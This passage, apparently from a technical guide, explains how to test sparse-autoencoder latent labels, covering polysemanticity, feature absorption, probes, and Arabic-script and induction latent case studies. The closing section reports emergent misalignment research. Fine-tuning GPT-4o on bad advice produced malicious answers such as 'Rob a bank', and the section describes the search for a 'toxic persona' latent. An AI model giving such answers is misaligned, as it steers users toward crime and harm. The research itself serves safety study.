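The right response is different in each case: several labels, a broader label, a label that holds only above some activation, or more investigation.

### Why a language model's own units mix meanings

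Interference between overlapping directions can give a unit mixed meanings, but a unit can also have several meanings without it. Bricken and colleagues calculated the loss for one on-off unit and four equally common situations, A to D. The loss was 0.82 if the unit responded to one situation and 0.69 if it responded to two. The loss is lower with two because a unit that is on half the time carries more information (1 bit) than one that is on a quarter of the time (0.81 bits).

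The researchers also tried to prevent superposition by training models with very sparse activations, sometimes with only one unit active at a time. The neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable.

This argument applies to the language model's own units because the model learns by predicting tokens, with a loss that depends on the logarithm of the probability it gives the right one. An SAE learns to minimise squared distance instead, which changes the result. Suppose the four situations correspond to four activation vectors of length 1, all at right angles, and the unit can switch between two reconstructions. If it responds only to A, it reconstructs A perfectly and uses the average of B, C and D for the rest, for a mean squared distance of ¾ × ⅔ = 0.5. Responding to both A and B also gives 0.5, because the squared distance is ½ in every situation. If A's vector is twice as long as the others,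 responding to A alone gives a smaller mean squared distance (0.5 against 0.875).

Bricken and colleagues therefore thought training an SAE on squared distance avoided this problem. They still didn't believe their latents were completely monosemantic and suspected that some polysemanticity was hidden in the low activations.

### Why an SAE can merge concepts

More recent theory gives a reason for SAEs to mix concepts after all. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) considers concepts that often occur together, unlike the four situations above, which never do. In its simplified model, each concept is either present or absent, and the concepts' directions are at right angles to one another.

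Suppose an SAE has only two latents for three concepts: floods, rivers and pianos. It can leave out one concept, or it can use a single latent for floods and rivers that adds both directions whenever it is active. Each direction that is missing or wrongly added increases the squared distance by 1. Pianos appear on 12% of tokens, never with floods or rivers. Floods and rivers appear together on 3% of tokens. The table shows the error rate under two assumptions about how often each appears without the other.

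| What the two latents represent | Each alone on 1% of tokens | Each alone on 5% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers; pianos | 4% | 8% |
| Floods; pianos | 4% | 8% |
| Floods; rivers | 12% | 12% |
| Floods and rivers merged; pianos | 2% | 10% |

Merging floods and rivers into one latent gives a lower error than leaving out either concept when each appears with the other more than half the time. If they usually appear apart, leaving one out gives a lower error. Merging also uses one active latent where separate latents would use two, so a limit on active latents can favour merging even in a large dictionary.

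The theory depends on strong assumptions, and the researchers present it as a guide to the principles rather than an exact account of real SAEs. But it suggests that a mixed latent may be harder to notice than a mixed neuron, because the latent may combine related concepts that look like one subject, such as floods and rivers, rather than unrelated ones, such as citations and Korean text.

### How noise gets in near zero

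Weak activations can look like extra meanings even if the latent has learned a single concept. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) explain this with a toy model in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The encoder measures how far an activation vector extends along one direction. When the concept is absent, the measurement averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1 due to interference from other concepts. When the concept is present, it averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

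An ordinary ReLU latent is active when its measurement exceeds a threshold, and its activation is the amount above that same threshold. With a threshold of 0, the activations are the right size when the concept is present, but the latent is also active on half of the tokens where it is absent. With a threshold of 1, the latent is active on only 16% of those tokens and still detects the concept 98% of the time, but a measurement of 2 now gives an activation of 1 instead of 2. Doubling every activation would correct this case, but a measurement of 1.5 would then give 1, and a measurement of 2.5 would give 3.

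Training can therefore favor a low threshold that lets in some noise. The usual sparsity penalty does little to prevent this because it is proportional to the size of the activation, so a false activation of 0.1 adds only a twentieth as much penalty as a true activation of 2. A JumpReLU avoids the conflict because it can set every value below 1 to zero and leave larger values unchanged.

The toy concept is present on half of all tokens, but real concepts are much rarer. If the toy concept were present on one token in a thousand, a threshold of 1 would produce about 160 false activations for every true one. Most of the texts that activate a latent could then be irrelevant, even if the latent has only one meaning. The researchers haven't tested this explanation and say it could be completely wrong.

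### Telling the cases apart

Reading examples from the whole activation range can help an interpreter tell noise from a second meaning. Noise should make the label fail mainly at low activations, while a second meaning can appear at any level. In Bricken and colleagues' blinded scoring, the median latent scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0 because the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A single reader may overlook a rare second meaning or write a label vague enough to cover both meanings.

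The PRISM method checks a unit for multiple meanings by clustering the text that activates it. It starts with 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of the unit's average activations. A language model converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and an algorithm sorts the vectors into five clusters. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, labels each cluster. PRISM rates a unit as more polysemantic when its five labels are less similar. The method always produces five clusters, so a unit with one meaning should get five similar labels.

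By this measure, latents from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs were the most monosemantic units tested, ahead of neurons from GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B and latents from a GPT-2 small SAE. But the labels for the Gemma latents were poor. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* also reports how well a unit's activations separate texts written to fit a label from ordinary text, where 0.5 is chance. Each unit's best label averaged 0.54 for the Gemma latents, against 0.85 for the GPT-2 XL neurons. Five similar labels are weak evidence of one meaning if none describes the latent well. The method also ignores weak activations, where some of the mixing of meanings may occur.

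Texts can also look different but activate a latent for the same reason. *PURE* (2024) describes a way to check this for neurons in image models. It measures how much each lower-layer unit contributed to a neuron's activation on each image, then clusters these patterns rather than the images themselves. The resulting groups were more coherent than groups based on activations. The attribution methods used for latents could provide similar patterns for text. If flood reports and concert reviews activate a latent through entirely different earlier latents, it probably has two meanings. But a latent with one meaning can also be activated through different earlier latents, as when it detects floods in both English and Korean.

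Researchers can then compare the latent's effect on each cluster. The latent promotes the same tokens on every text, so the clusters differ in which of those tokens come next. Bricken and colleagues multiply the latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that follows. Suppose a latent has a logit weight of 3 for both "levee" and "cello". An activation of 4 would score 12 before "levee" in a flood report and before "cello" in a concert review, which suggests two meanings. If the scores in one cluster are all near zero, those activations may be noise. If the same tokens score highly in every cluster, the texts may share a property that isn't obvious, as with the neuron that promotes "John" in two unrelated settings. In early layers, where much of the effect is indirect, setting the latent to zero on each cluster is a better test.

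A larger dictionary may also separate the meanings. Suppose a latent's decoder vector is an equal mix of two directions at right angles, and a larger SAE has a latent for each direction. Each new latent would have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the old one, but the two new latents would have a cosine similarity of 0 with each other. If the old latent represented one broad concept, the new latents should also be similar to each other.

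A latent that splits into several in a larger dictionary didn't necessarily mix meanings, because latents for coherent concepts split too. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. They also found that latents can merge in a larger dictionary, so there may be no clean set of pieces to compare with the original latent. Leask and colleagues distinguish latents in a larger SAE that refine existing ones from "novel" latents, which resemble nothing in the smaller SAE. Novel latents aren't evidence about what a latent in the smaller SAE mixed together.

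### How many latents are mixed?

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs with the activations of the model they were trained on, Gemma 2 2B. For each of four parts of speech, the researchers listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how many units appeared in all four lists. The overlap was about 38% for the model's own units, 18% for an SAE with 16,000 latents, and lower still for one with 65,000.

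The remaining 18% aren't necessarily polysemantic. A latent for text about football, for example, would be active on both nouns and verbs. Choosing units by average activation also favours dense latents, which are likely to be active on every part of speech.

Their second measure compares the distribution of a unit's activations across concepts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For parts of speech, the average score rose from 0.34 in the model to 0.54 in the smaller SAE and 0.60 in the larger one. But a latent that activates at 2 on Korean and 8 on citations would score well despite having two meanings. A unit whose activations all come from one concept scores 1, even if it was active only once, which raises the average for SAEs with many rare latents.

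The number of latents active at once also affects whether a latent carries more than one meaning. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) looks for latents that represent the first letter of a token. In an SAE with an average of 640 active latents per token, the main latent for a letter was active on at least half of the tokens starting with that letter for an average of 8.9 different letters. An average of 640 is extreme, since Paulo and Belrose allowed only 32 active latents in their SAEs.

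This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory that a tight limit on active latents encourages merging. The theorem describes the least mixed SAE possible for a given limit and reconstruction error, and ordinary training doesn't optimize for that SAE.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tests SAEs on words with several senses. It reports that specificity improved with dictionary size only up to a limit, and that it was better in deeper layers.

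None of these results is a count of latents with unrelated meanings, and Mencattini and colleagues doubt that the usual metrics can provide one. Their theory implies that if one SAE has both fewer active latents and a lower reconstruction error than another, it should be more polysemantic. They checked nine standard metrics on pairs of publicly available Gemma SAEs. Automated interpretability scores gave the opposite order for 89% of the pairs of TopK SAEs, whereas random scores would do so for half. The best metric, which tests how well a few latents can identify known concepts, still did so for 35%. But the theorem is about the best possible SAEs, not any two trained ones, so the test may be at fault rather than the metrics.

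### Hidden common properties

Some latents that seem to mix several meanings may have a single meaning that is hard to see. The best example is one of the three base64 latents in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096. The other two fire mainly on letters and digits, but this one had no obvious rule.

The latent responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", the base64 encoding of six spaces, which led the researchers to decode the strings in its top examples. These strings contained ordinary text characters, while none of the top examples for the other two latents did. The latent apparently responds to base64 that encodes text rather than images or other data. Nobody could see this by reading the encoded strings. Decoding them also takes care, because every four base64 characters encode three characters of text and the groups have to start in the right place.

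This is a good reason not to call a latent polysemantic just because its examples look unrelated. But an interpreter who keeps looking can find something in common between almost any two texts, so a proposed property has to predict new cases. For the base64 latent, someone could encode English sentences and random bytes in base64, then check whether the latent is active on the sentences and mostly inactive on the random bytes.

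## Do labels agree with labelled datasets and trained probes?

People have annotated public datasets for some concepts, such as whether a review is positive or negative, whether a sentence is grammatical, and what topic a news story covers. An interpreter who thinks a latent represents one of these concepts can check whether the latent's activations match the annotations. The annotations serve the same purpose as the proxies used for scripts and DNA, but they cover concepts that no short program can recognise.

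### The latent as a classifier

The interpreter runs each text through the model and the SAE and records one number, such as the latent's activation on the last token. A threshold turns that number into a yes or no, which the interpreter compares with the annotation. Studies of this kind usually report precision and recall, the statistical names for specificity and sensitivity, and combine them in one score:

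F1 = 2 × correct hits / (texts the latent marks + texts that contain the concept)

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either precision or recall is low. A latent may score low because the concept is hard to detect from that layer by any method, so researchers usually compare its F1 with that of a linear probe. The probe is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation vector, with weights fitted to the annotations.

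In this invented example, an interpreter has labelled a latent "floods" and tests it on 1,000 sentences, 200 of them about floods:

| Detector | Sentences marked | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, threshold 0 | 120 | 80 | 67% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Latent, threshold 1 | 80 | 76 | 95% | 38% | 0.54 |
| Latent, threshold 3 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Linear probe | 200 | 184 | 92% | 92% | 0.92 |

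A threshold of 1 gives the best F1. No threshold can raise recall above 40%, because the latent is at zero on the other 120 flood sentences. An active latent almost always means the sentence is about a flood, but an inactive latent is very weak evidence that it isn't. The probe's score shows that the activation vectors do contain information about floods for most of the sentences the latent misses. If those sentences turn out to be about coastal floods, the label should become "river floods". If they have nothing obvious in common, the interpreter can keep the label but should state the recall beside it.

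As with hand-written prompts, the interpreter has to choose the latent and the threshold on different examples from those used for the final score. *ConceptScope* (2025) does this for six annotated image datasets, with labels for attributes such as textures, emotions and actions. It picks one latent per attribute on the training images and reaches an average F1 of 0.72. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* also controls for the size of the search, since a larger dictionary offers more candidates and so more chance matches. It repeats the matching with an untrained SAE of the same size and subtracts that score.

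### The first-letter study

Spelling is a convenient test because nobody disputes which letter a word starts with. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained 26 probes, one for each letter, on the residual stream vector at that word. For each probe, they found the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to it. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a couple.

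They repeated this across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The quality of the latents varied widely, but no SAE matched the probes. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many tended to have the reverse. The best number of active latents depended on the letter. A rare letter such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs, while others did best with 30 to 50 active latents.

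Latent 6510 in one layer-3 SAE seems to represent "starts with S". Its F1 is 0.81, and it activates on most words that begin with S. It is inactive on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 activates on "short" instead, and its dashboard shows only variants of that word.

Latent 1085's decoder vector also points slightly towards the probe's direction for S, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as large as latent 6510's usually is, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Setting it to zero hurt the model's spelling answer far more than removing any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from latent 1085's contribution, so the "short" latent was supplying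 the information about the first letter.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. Nothing on latent 6510's dashboard would reveal it.

### Why sparsity leaves holes

Absorption can arise when one concept implies another. Every "short" starts with S, but most words that start with S aren't "short". Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions P and C, at right angles and each of length 1, so that the activation vector for "short" is P + C. An SAE could represent them in two ways:

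| | Encoder of the S latent | Decoder of the "short" latent | Activations on "short" | Activations on other S words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | P | C | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Full absorption | P − C | C + P | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |

Both versions reconstruct every word perfectly. On "short", the total activation is 2 without absorption and 1 with it, so a penalty on total activation favours absorption. If 5% of tokens contain both concepts and another 20% contain only the general one, absorption lowers the average total from 0.30 to 0.25. Many SAEs keep every decoder vector at length 1, in which case the "short" latent needs an activation of √2 and the average is 0.27, still below 0.30. A latent can detect every S word except "short" by using the encoder P − C, which subtracts the direction specific to "short".

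The researchers tested this on artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped activating where both were present. When they let the strength of the general feature vary, its latent sometimes remained weakly active, at about 0.2 instead of 1, which they call partial absorption. A weaker form of absorption appeared even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. Absorption also appeared in an SAE that limits the number of active latents without penalizing the size of their activations.

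The same saving is possible for categories unrelated to spelling, such as nouns, mammals and countries in Asia, because they also have more specific members. Latents for these categories could have similar gaps, but a researcher would need reliable annotations to find them.

### Measuring absorption

A latent can also miss words because its concept is split between two latents. One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with an upper-case "L". Each misses the tokens the other covers, but both are easy to label. To set such cases aside, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on one latent, then on two, and so on, and treated an extra latent as part of the split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08.

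They then looked at words that the linear probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's main latents. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent, slightly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the spelling answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. It was higher in wider and sparser SAEs, and every language model SAE they tested had some absorption. The measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention heads have copied the letter to the position where the model answers.

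*Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* (Jakub Dvořák, 2026) reports a mean absorption rate of 3.2% for layer 12 of the same model, ranging from 12.7% in an SAE with 22 active latents per token to 1.0% in one with 445. If a letter latent missed 20% of its words, a rate of 3.2% would account for only about a sixth of the misses. Chanin and colleagues consider the strict definition an underestimate because it leaves out partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents.

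*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, counts those cases too. Each word's score is the share of the probe's direction that comes from latents other than the main ones. If the main latents contribute 1 unit and the others contribute 3, the score is 3/4. Across seven SAE designs, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

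This measure works at every layer, but it doesn't check whether the model uses the other latents. Dvořák compared the two approaches on whether a token starts with a capital letter. A version of the SAEBench measure found one dominant substitute latent on 12% of 130 tokens, compared with 3% for random directions. The test based on the model's answers found none in 727 tokens for Gemma 2 2B and none in 273 for Gemma 2 9B, although the larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time. The gap is modest and comes from one property, but it is a reason to be careful about calling a latent absorbed on geometric evidence alone.

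Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for something nearly opposite, in which latents for apples, bananas and pears collapse into one for fruit. Suppose that k fruits are present at once, that each active latent costs λ, and that each fruit has its own component of length α besides the shared direction. Separate latents cost λk and reconstruct perfectly. A single fruit latent costs λ but leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper when

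λ > α² × k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, separate latents give a lower loss for two fruits (0.8 against 0.9), but the shared latent does for three (1.15 against 1.2). The shared latent would have high recall and low precision as an apple detector, the reverse of the S latent's problem. In SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m, the arrangement of decoder vectors broadly followed the predicted order on noun families not used to design the measure. Zhang and colleagues switched to this measure after their preregistered one turned out to depend mostly on family size, so an independent replication would help.

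Latents can also miss a concept when it appears with another, even if the two aren't hierarchically related. *Beyond a Bag of Features* reports that, in artificial data, some latents that were active on each of two features alone were inactive when the features appeared together, while few unexpected latents became active. A test set of simple, single-subject texts would not reveal these misses.

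### Do latents make good probes?

Researchers have also used annotated datasets to compare whole SAEs. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) looked for the single latent that best predicted the annotations in each of 61 yes-or-no datasets and scored the SAE by the size of the prediction errors. They reported that this score, which they called the probe loss, was quite noisy. They also used an algorithm to label each latent with a set of short token patterns, then measured the precision and recall of those patterns on new text. Such labels are easy to check, but they suit latents that respond to particular phrases much better than latents that depend on a whole passage.

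*SAEBench* has a similar probing test, with 35 tasks such as identifying a person's profession, the language of a document or the topic of a news story. For each task, it picks the latent whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples and trains a classifier on that latent alone. Every SAE did much better than the same method applied to single coordinates of the residual stream, which scored 0.65 in Gemma 2 2B. This is a weak baseline, though, since nobody expects a single coordinate to have a meaning. The SAEs' scores were also too close together to show much about which SAEs were better.

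Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 datasets, with tasks from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another, and trained five kinds of ordinary probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations. They then added probes built from 16 or 128 SAE latents. For each dataset, they chose whichever method did best on validation data and recorded its score on new data. They chose an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than with ordinary probes alone. SAE probes also didn't help on average when training data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabelled, and they often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

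On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes that used every token in the text won 19.6% of the time against ordinary probes that used only the last token. That figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used every token.

These results concern prediction, so they don't show that labels are wrong. A latent can clearly detect one narrow thing and still lose to a probe fitted to the exact question. But one of the failures does give a reason to narrow a label. At recognising the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text (chance is 0.5). When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was most active on the English and completely inactive on the French. "Living rooms" would therefore be too broad a label, which the English dataset alone didn't show.

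### When the annotations are at fault

In the same study, one latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but had an AUROC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences that linguists judged acceptable or unacceptable. Kantamneni and colleagues read the sentences that activated the latent but were marked grammatical in CoLA, and found that many were ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority verdict disagreed with CoLA's label on 25% of them. If CoLA's labels are wrong in all of those cases, a perfect detector of ungrammatical sentences would appear only 75% accurate.

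On the sentences that language models judged to be mislabelled in CoLA, the single latent beat a probe made of 128 latents, which in turn beat an ordinary linear probe. This makes sense, because both probes were trained on the mistaken labels. Once the researchers knew to look, an ordinary probe flagged most of the same sentences, so the latent had no special ability to expose the errors. The figure of 25% may also be too high. CoLA's developers found that native speakers disagreed with its labels only 13% of the time, and language models may share a standard of grammar with the model under study that differs from the linguists'.

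A high score on a labelled dataset can also mislead. In another dataset, one latent separated texts by people from texts by ChatGPT with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responds mainly to full stops. The researchers had read the activations at the last token, and the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An interpreter who trusted the score would have labelled the latent "AI-written text". In a different case, the dataset was right and the automatic label was wrong. The latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was about the names of researchers.

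### A task whose variables are known

Annotations record categories that people care about, which a model may not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, therefore chose a task that earlier researchers had analysed in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". The earlier work suggested that three variables matter: the repeated name, the other name, and which came first.

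One supervised dictionary has a separate vector for each value of each variable. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over prompts with that answer minus the average over all prompts. If those averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0). A prompt's reconstruction is the overall average plus the vectors for its values of the three variables.

A dictionary like this is useful as a yardstick only if the variables are ones the model really uses, so the researchers tested that first:

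1. They replaced the activations with their reconstructions and checked that the model still preferred "Mary" to "John".
2. They removed the reconstructions, leaving only the part they didn't explain, and checked that the preference weakened.
3. They swapped one vector for another, such as Mary's for a different name's, and checked that the model's answer changed to match.

The supervised dictionary passed all three. Other choices of variables did no better, and a more flexible set ended up approximating the original vectors.

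The researchers then ran the same tests on SAEs and scored individual latents by F1 against categories such as "the answer is Mary". The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task, and some newer designs, when trained on text from the task itself, let the researchers edit the answer about as well as the supervised dictionary did. The SAEs also tended to split what seems like one concept into many latents. Because the tests had already shown that the model uses these categories, a latent's low recall can be attributed to the SAE rather than to a poor choice of category. The drawback is that someone has to do the work of identifying the variables separately for each task.

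### A poor detector or the wrong category?

In a discussion of *A is for Absorption* on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked why absorption is a defect, since the latent might mean "starts with E, except 'elephant'" and the interpreter's label might be wrong. Joseph Bloom, who supervised the project, replied to a similar question that the probe's success shows that the model does represent the first letter of the missed words. In his view, the exception comes from the SAE and does not reflect how the model works.

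Bloom's argument about the model is stronger than the reader's, although the reader is right that "starts with E, except 'elephant'" describes more accurately when the latent is active. The strongest evidence is the intervention on "short". The model's answer depended on the S direction there as it did for other words, and only the latent that supplied that direction had changed. A probe alone would have been weaker evidence, because a probe can combine any signals that happen to predict the annotation. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a probe that predicts when a physics model will misjudge a particle's direction, with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the tests for that concept. The model might have no unit that represents an upcoming error and still carry several signals, spread over many latents, that a probe can combine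 to predict one.

When a latent doesn't match a labelled dataset, the interpreter can first check whether a probe trained on the same activations detects the category. If the probe fails too, the category probably isn't there in a simple form, and the latent's low score is weak evidence against the latent. If the probe succeeds, the interpreter can remove or change the probe's direction in the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. If it does, the model uses the category, and the latent detects it incompletely. If nothing changes, the category may be something people can read from the activations but the model doesn't use.

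The misses also help show whether a label is too broad. In the French case, they followed a rule that the interpreter could state and test on new languages, so the label was too broad. The miss at "short" follows no spelling rule, and another latent is active there instead. Adding a few more latents to the comparison can show how the concept is divided among them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* builds such groups automatically, counting the concept as present if any latent in the group is active, and finds that the groups match human annotations better than single latents do.

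It also checks the matches with minimal pairs of synthetic images, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid to striped. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to respond less reliably to these edits, so some of their extra agreement with the dataset probably came from things that appear alongside the concept.

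## What does a full investigation of one latent look like?

A few studies have applied most of the tests described so far to a single latent. An early template for such studies was a 2020 study of curve-detecting neurons in an image-recognition network, which supplied the expected-value plot and a set of criteria for judging what a neuron detects. The three investigations below concern a script, a next-word prediction and a type of personality, ordered from the easiest label to test to the hardest.

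### The Arabic script latent

The latent's full name, A/1/3450, means latent 3450 of the 4,096 in training run 1 on model A, which has one layer and 512 MLP neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to establish five claims about the latent: that it is specific, that it is sensitive, that it has a fitting effect on the output, that it isn't simply a copy of one neuron, and that it is universal, meaning that dictionary learning on a different model finds a similar latent.

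The latent responds to Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which all use Arabic script. By an automatic check for Arabic characters, 81% of the tokens that activated the latent were in this script. The share rose from 25% at the weakest activations to 98% at strong ones. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all tokens, so even 25% is nearly 200 times the usual share.

The latent's activations had a correlation of 0.74 with the check over 40 million tokens. If the latent were only ever on or off, that correlation and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68% (0.74² / 0.81). This is only a rough guide because activations vary in size, but the latent clearly misses some Arabic.

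The researchers then looked at what the latent missed. In their random examples, it was inactive on five cases of the prefix "al-" (ال), the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another latent, A/1/3134, was active in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. A/1/3450 is typically active only on the second of these, and A/1/3399 covers the first. A more exact label would be "Arabic script, except for 'al-' and the first halves of split characters". The missing prefix looks like feature absorption, but the study was done before tests for absorption existed.

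The researchers checked the latent's effect on the model's output in three ways. First, they looked at its logit weights. A small group of tokens had much higher weights than the rest, and these were Arabic characters and tokens that begin a character split across several tokens. Second, they set the latent to zero on real text. In one passage where the latent had been active on every token, the model became worse at predicting all the Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts. Third, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value while the model continued the text. The continuation matched the label.

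The fourth claim matters because dictionary learning might have returned a neuron that was already easy to interpret. The researchers looked for neurons with Arabic among their top 20 texts and found only one, which had a single Arabic text. They also examined the latent's decoder vector, which has one entry for each of the 512 neurons. The vector has length 1, so if all its entries were equal in size, each would be about 0.04. Instead, 27 entries were at least 0.1, so the latent draws on many neurons, though not equally.

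The three largest entries of the decoder vector by magnitude were all negative. Neuron activations can't fall below zero in this model, so a latent that mainly lowers several neurons can't be a copy of one. The closest matching neuron, the one for mixed non-English languages, promotes many Russian and Korean tokens. A combination of two or three neurons might match better, but this is unlikely because the decoder vector is spread across many neurons.

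The evidence for the fifth claim is the matching latent in the second model, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's. Both models had the same design and training data, so the match doesn't show that a larger model or one trained on different text would have a similar latent.

The researchers repeated the protocol on latents for DNA, base64 and Hebrew, whose correlations with their counterparts in the other model were 0.92, 0.85 and 0.92. They had earlier found a base64 neuron in a model with a different design and somewhat different training data, which gives the base64 result some further support.

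### The "board" latent

Kissane and colleagues applied a similar protocol to a latent in the second layer of a two-layer model, using an SAE trained on the outputs of the attention heads. If "chalkboard" has appeared in a text and the text reaches "chalk" again, a model can predict "board" by copying what followed last time, which researchers call induction. Kissane and colleagues proposed the label "'board' is next by induction" for the latent.

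This label is easy to turn into a proxy that marks a token if the same token appeared earlier in the text followed by "board". Above its weakest activations, the latent was highly specific to these tokens, and they accounted for most of its total activation.

The latent also had false positives at low activations. Among those in the middle of the range, the researchers found looser cases of induction that the proxy had missed. They suggest that others come from interference or from the small dictionary, which has about 16,000 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but they didn't test either cause.

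To test sensitivity, they searched a million tokens and found 68 cases that the proxy marked and the latent missed. They read all 68 and found that each fitted the pattern, but "board" was clearly not the word to expect, often because the text gave stronger evidence for repeating something else. In one piece of code, "on" came before "Board" in one line and before "Challenge", "Offer" and other words in the lines that followed.

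Calculating the latent's sensitivity requires the number of cases it caught as well as the 68 it missed. Its sensitivity would be 90% if it caught 612 cases and 50% if it caught 68. The content of the misses is more informative than their number. They suggest that the latent tracks whether "board" is a likely continuation, not just whether the pattern is present. A sceptic could object that the researchers narrowed the concept after seeing the misses, but someone could test the narrower label on new text. If it is right, the latent should become less active as evidence for a different continuation builds up.

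They also used a few prompts to test two rival labels. The first was that the latent responds to induction in general, whatever the next word. They gave the model a random sequence of tokens and then repeated it, so that induction could predict every token in the second half. The latent was active only where "board" came next. The second was that the latent is active whenever the model expects "board", for any reason. They wrote a sentence about a student in a classroom running her fingernails "on a chalk", which makes "board" an obvious continuation without any repetition. The latent was inactive, but it became active when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence.

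"Board" had the highest logit weight of any token. The researchers then removed the latent wherever it was active in 10 million tokens and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Positions where "board" was the correct next token accounted for 82% of the total damage. Some of the other 18% may come from the weak activations that don't fit the label.

Because the SAE takes the attention heads' outputs as its input, the researchers could also check how the latent becomes active. Using direct feature attribution, they found that one head, 1.6, explained 94% of the variance in the heads' contributions. When they broke the contributions down by source position, earlier "board" tokens explained most of the variance, and over 99.9% of it when the latent's activation was above 5. This fits the account of induction as copying. The Arabic investigation didn't include this check.

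But head 1.6 also produces hundreds of other latents, so it isn't a "board" detector. The researchers found these latents by splitting each latent's decoder vector into one piece per head. A head's score is the length of its piece divided by the total length of all the pieces. If two heads had pieces of length 0.96 and 0.28, their scores would be 0.77 and 0.23.

Head 1.6 had a score of at least 0.6 for 586 other latents. For each one, the researchers took the token with the highest logit weight and collected 200 texts containing it. When a pair of tokens ending in that token appears twice, an induction latent should be inactive on the pair's first token the first time and active on it the second time. Of the 586 latents, 450 behaved this way more than 60% of the time, compared with 3 of 500 latents to which head 1.6 contributed little. The researchers call the method crude and expect both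 false positives and false negatives. But it shows that the "board" latent belongs to a large family, about 5% of the active dictionary, whose members mostly behave as induction latents should.

### The toxic persona latent

Researchers at OpenAI found the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o, a large commercial model, while looking for the cause of "emergent misalignment". In this effect, fine-tuning a model (training it further on examples of one task) also makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Earlier work had shown the effect in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. After fine-tuning on bad car advice, for example, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money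 with "Rob a bank".

They searched for latents behind this change in four steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before any chat training.
2. They ran 44 test prompts through the chat model before and after fine-tuning and ranked latents by how much their average activation had risen across nine misaligned models.
3. They took 1,000 latents with large rises, added each one's decoder vector to the original model's activations, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
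4. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40 so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, then chose the ten latents with the strongest effects.

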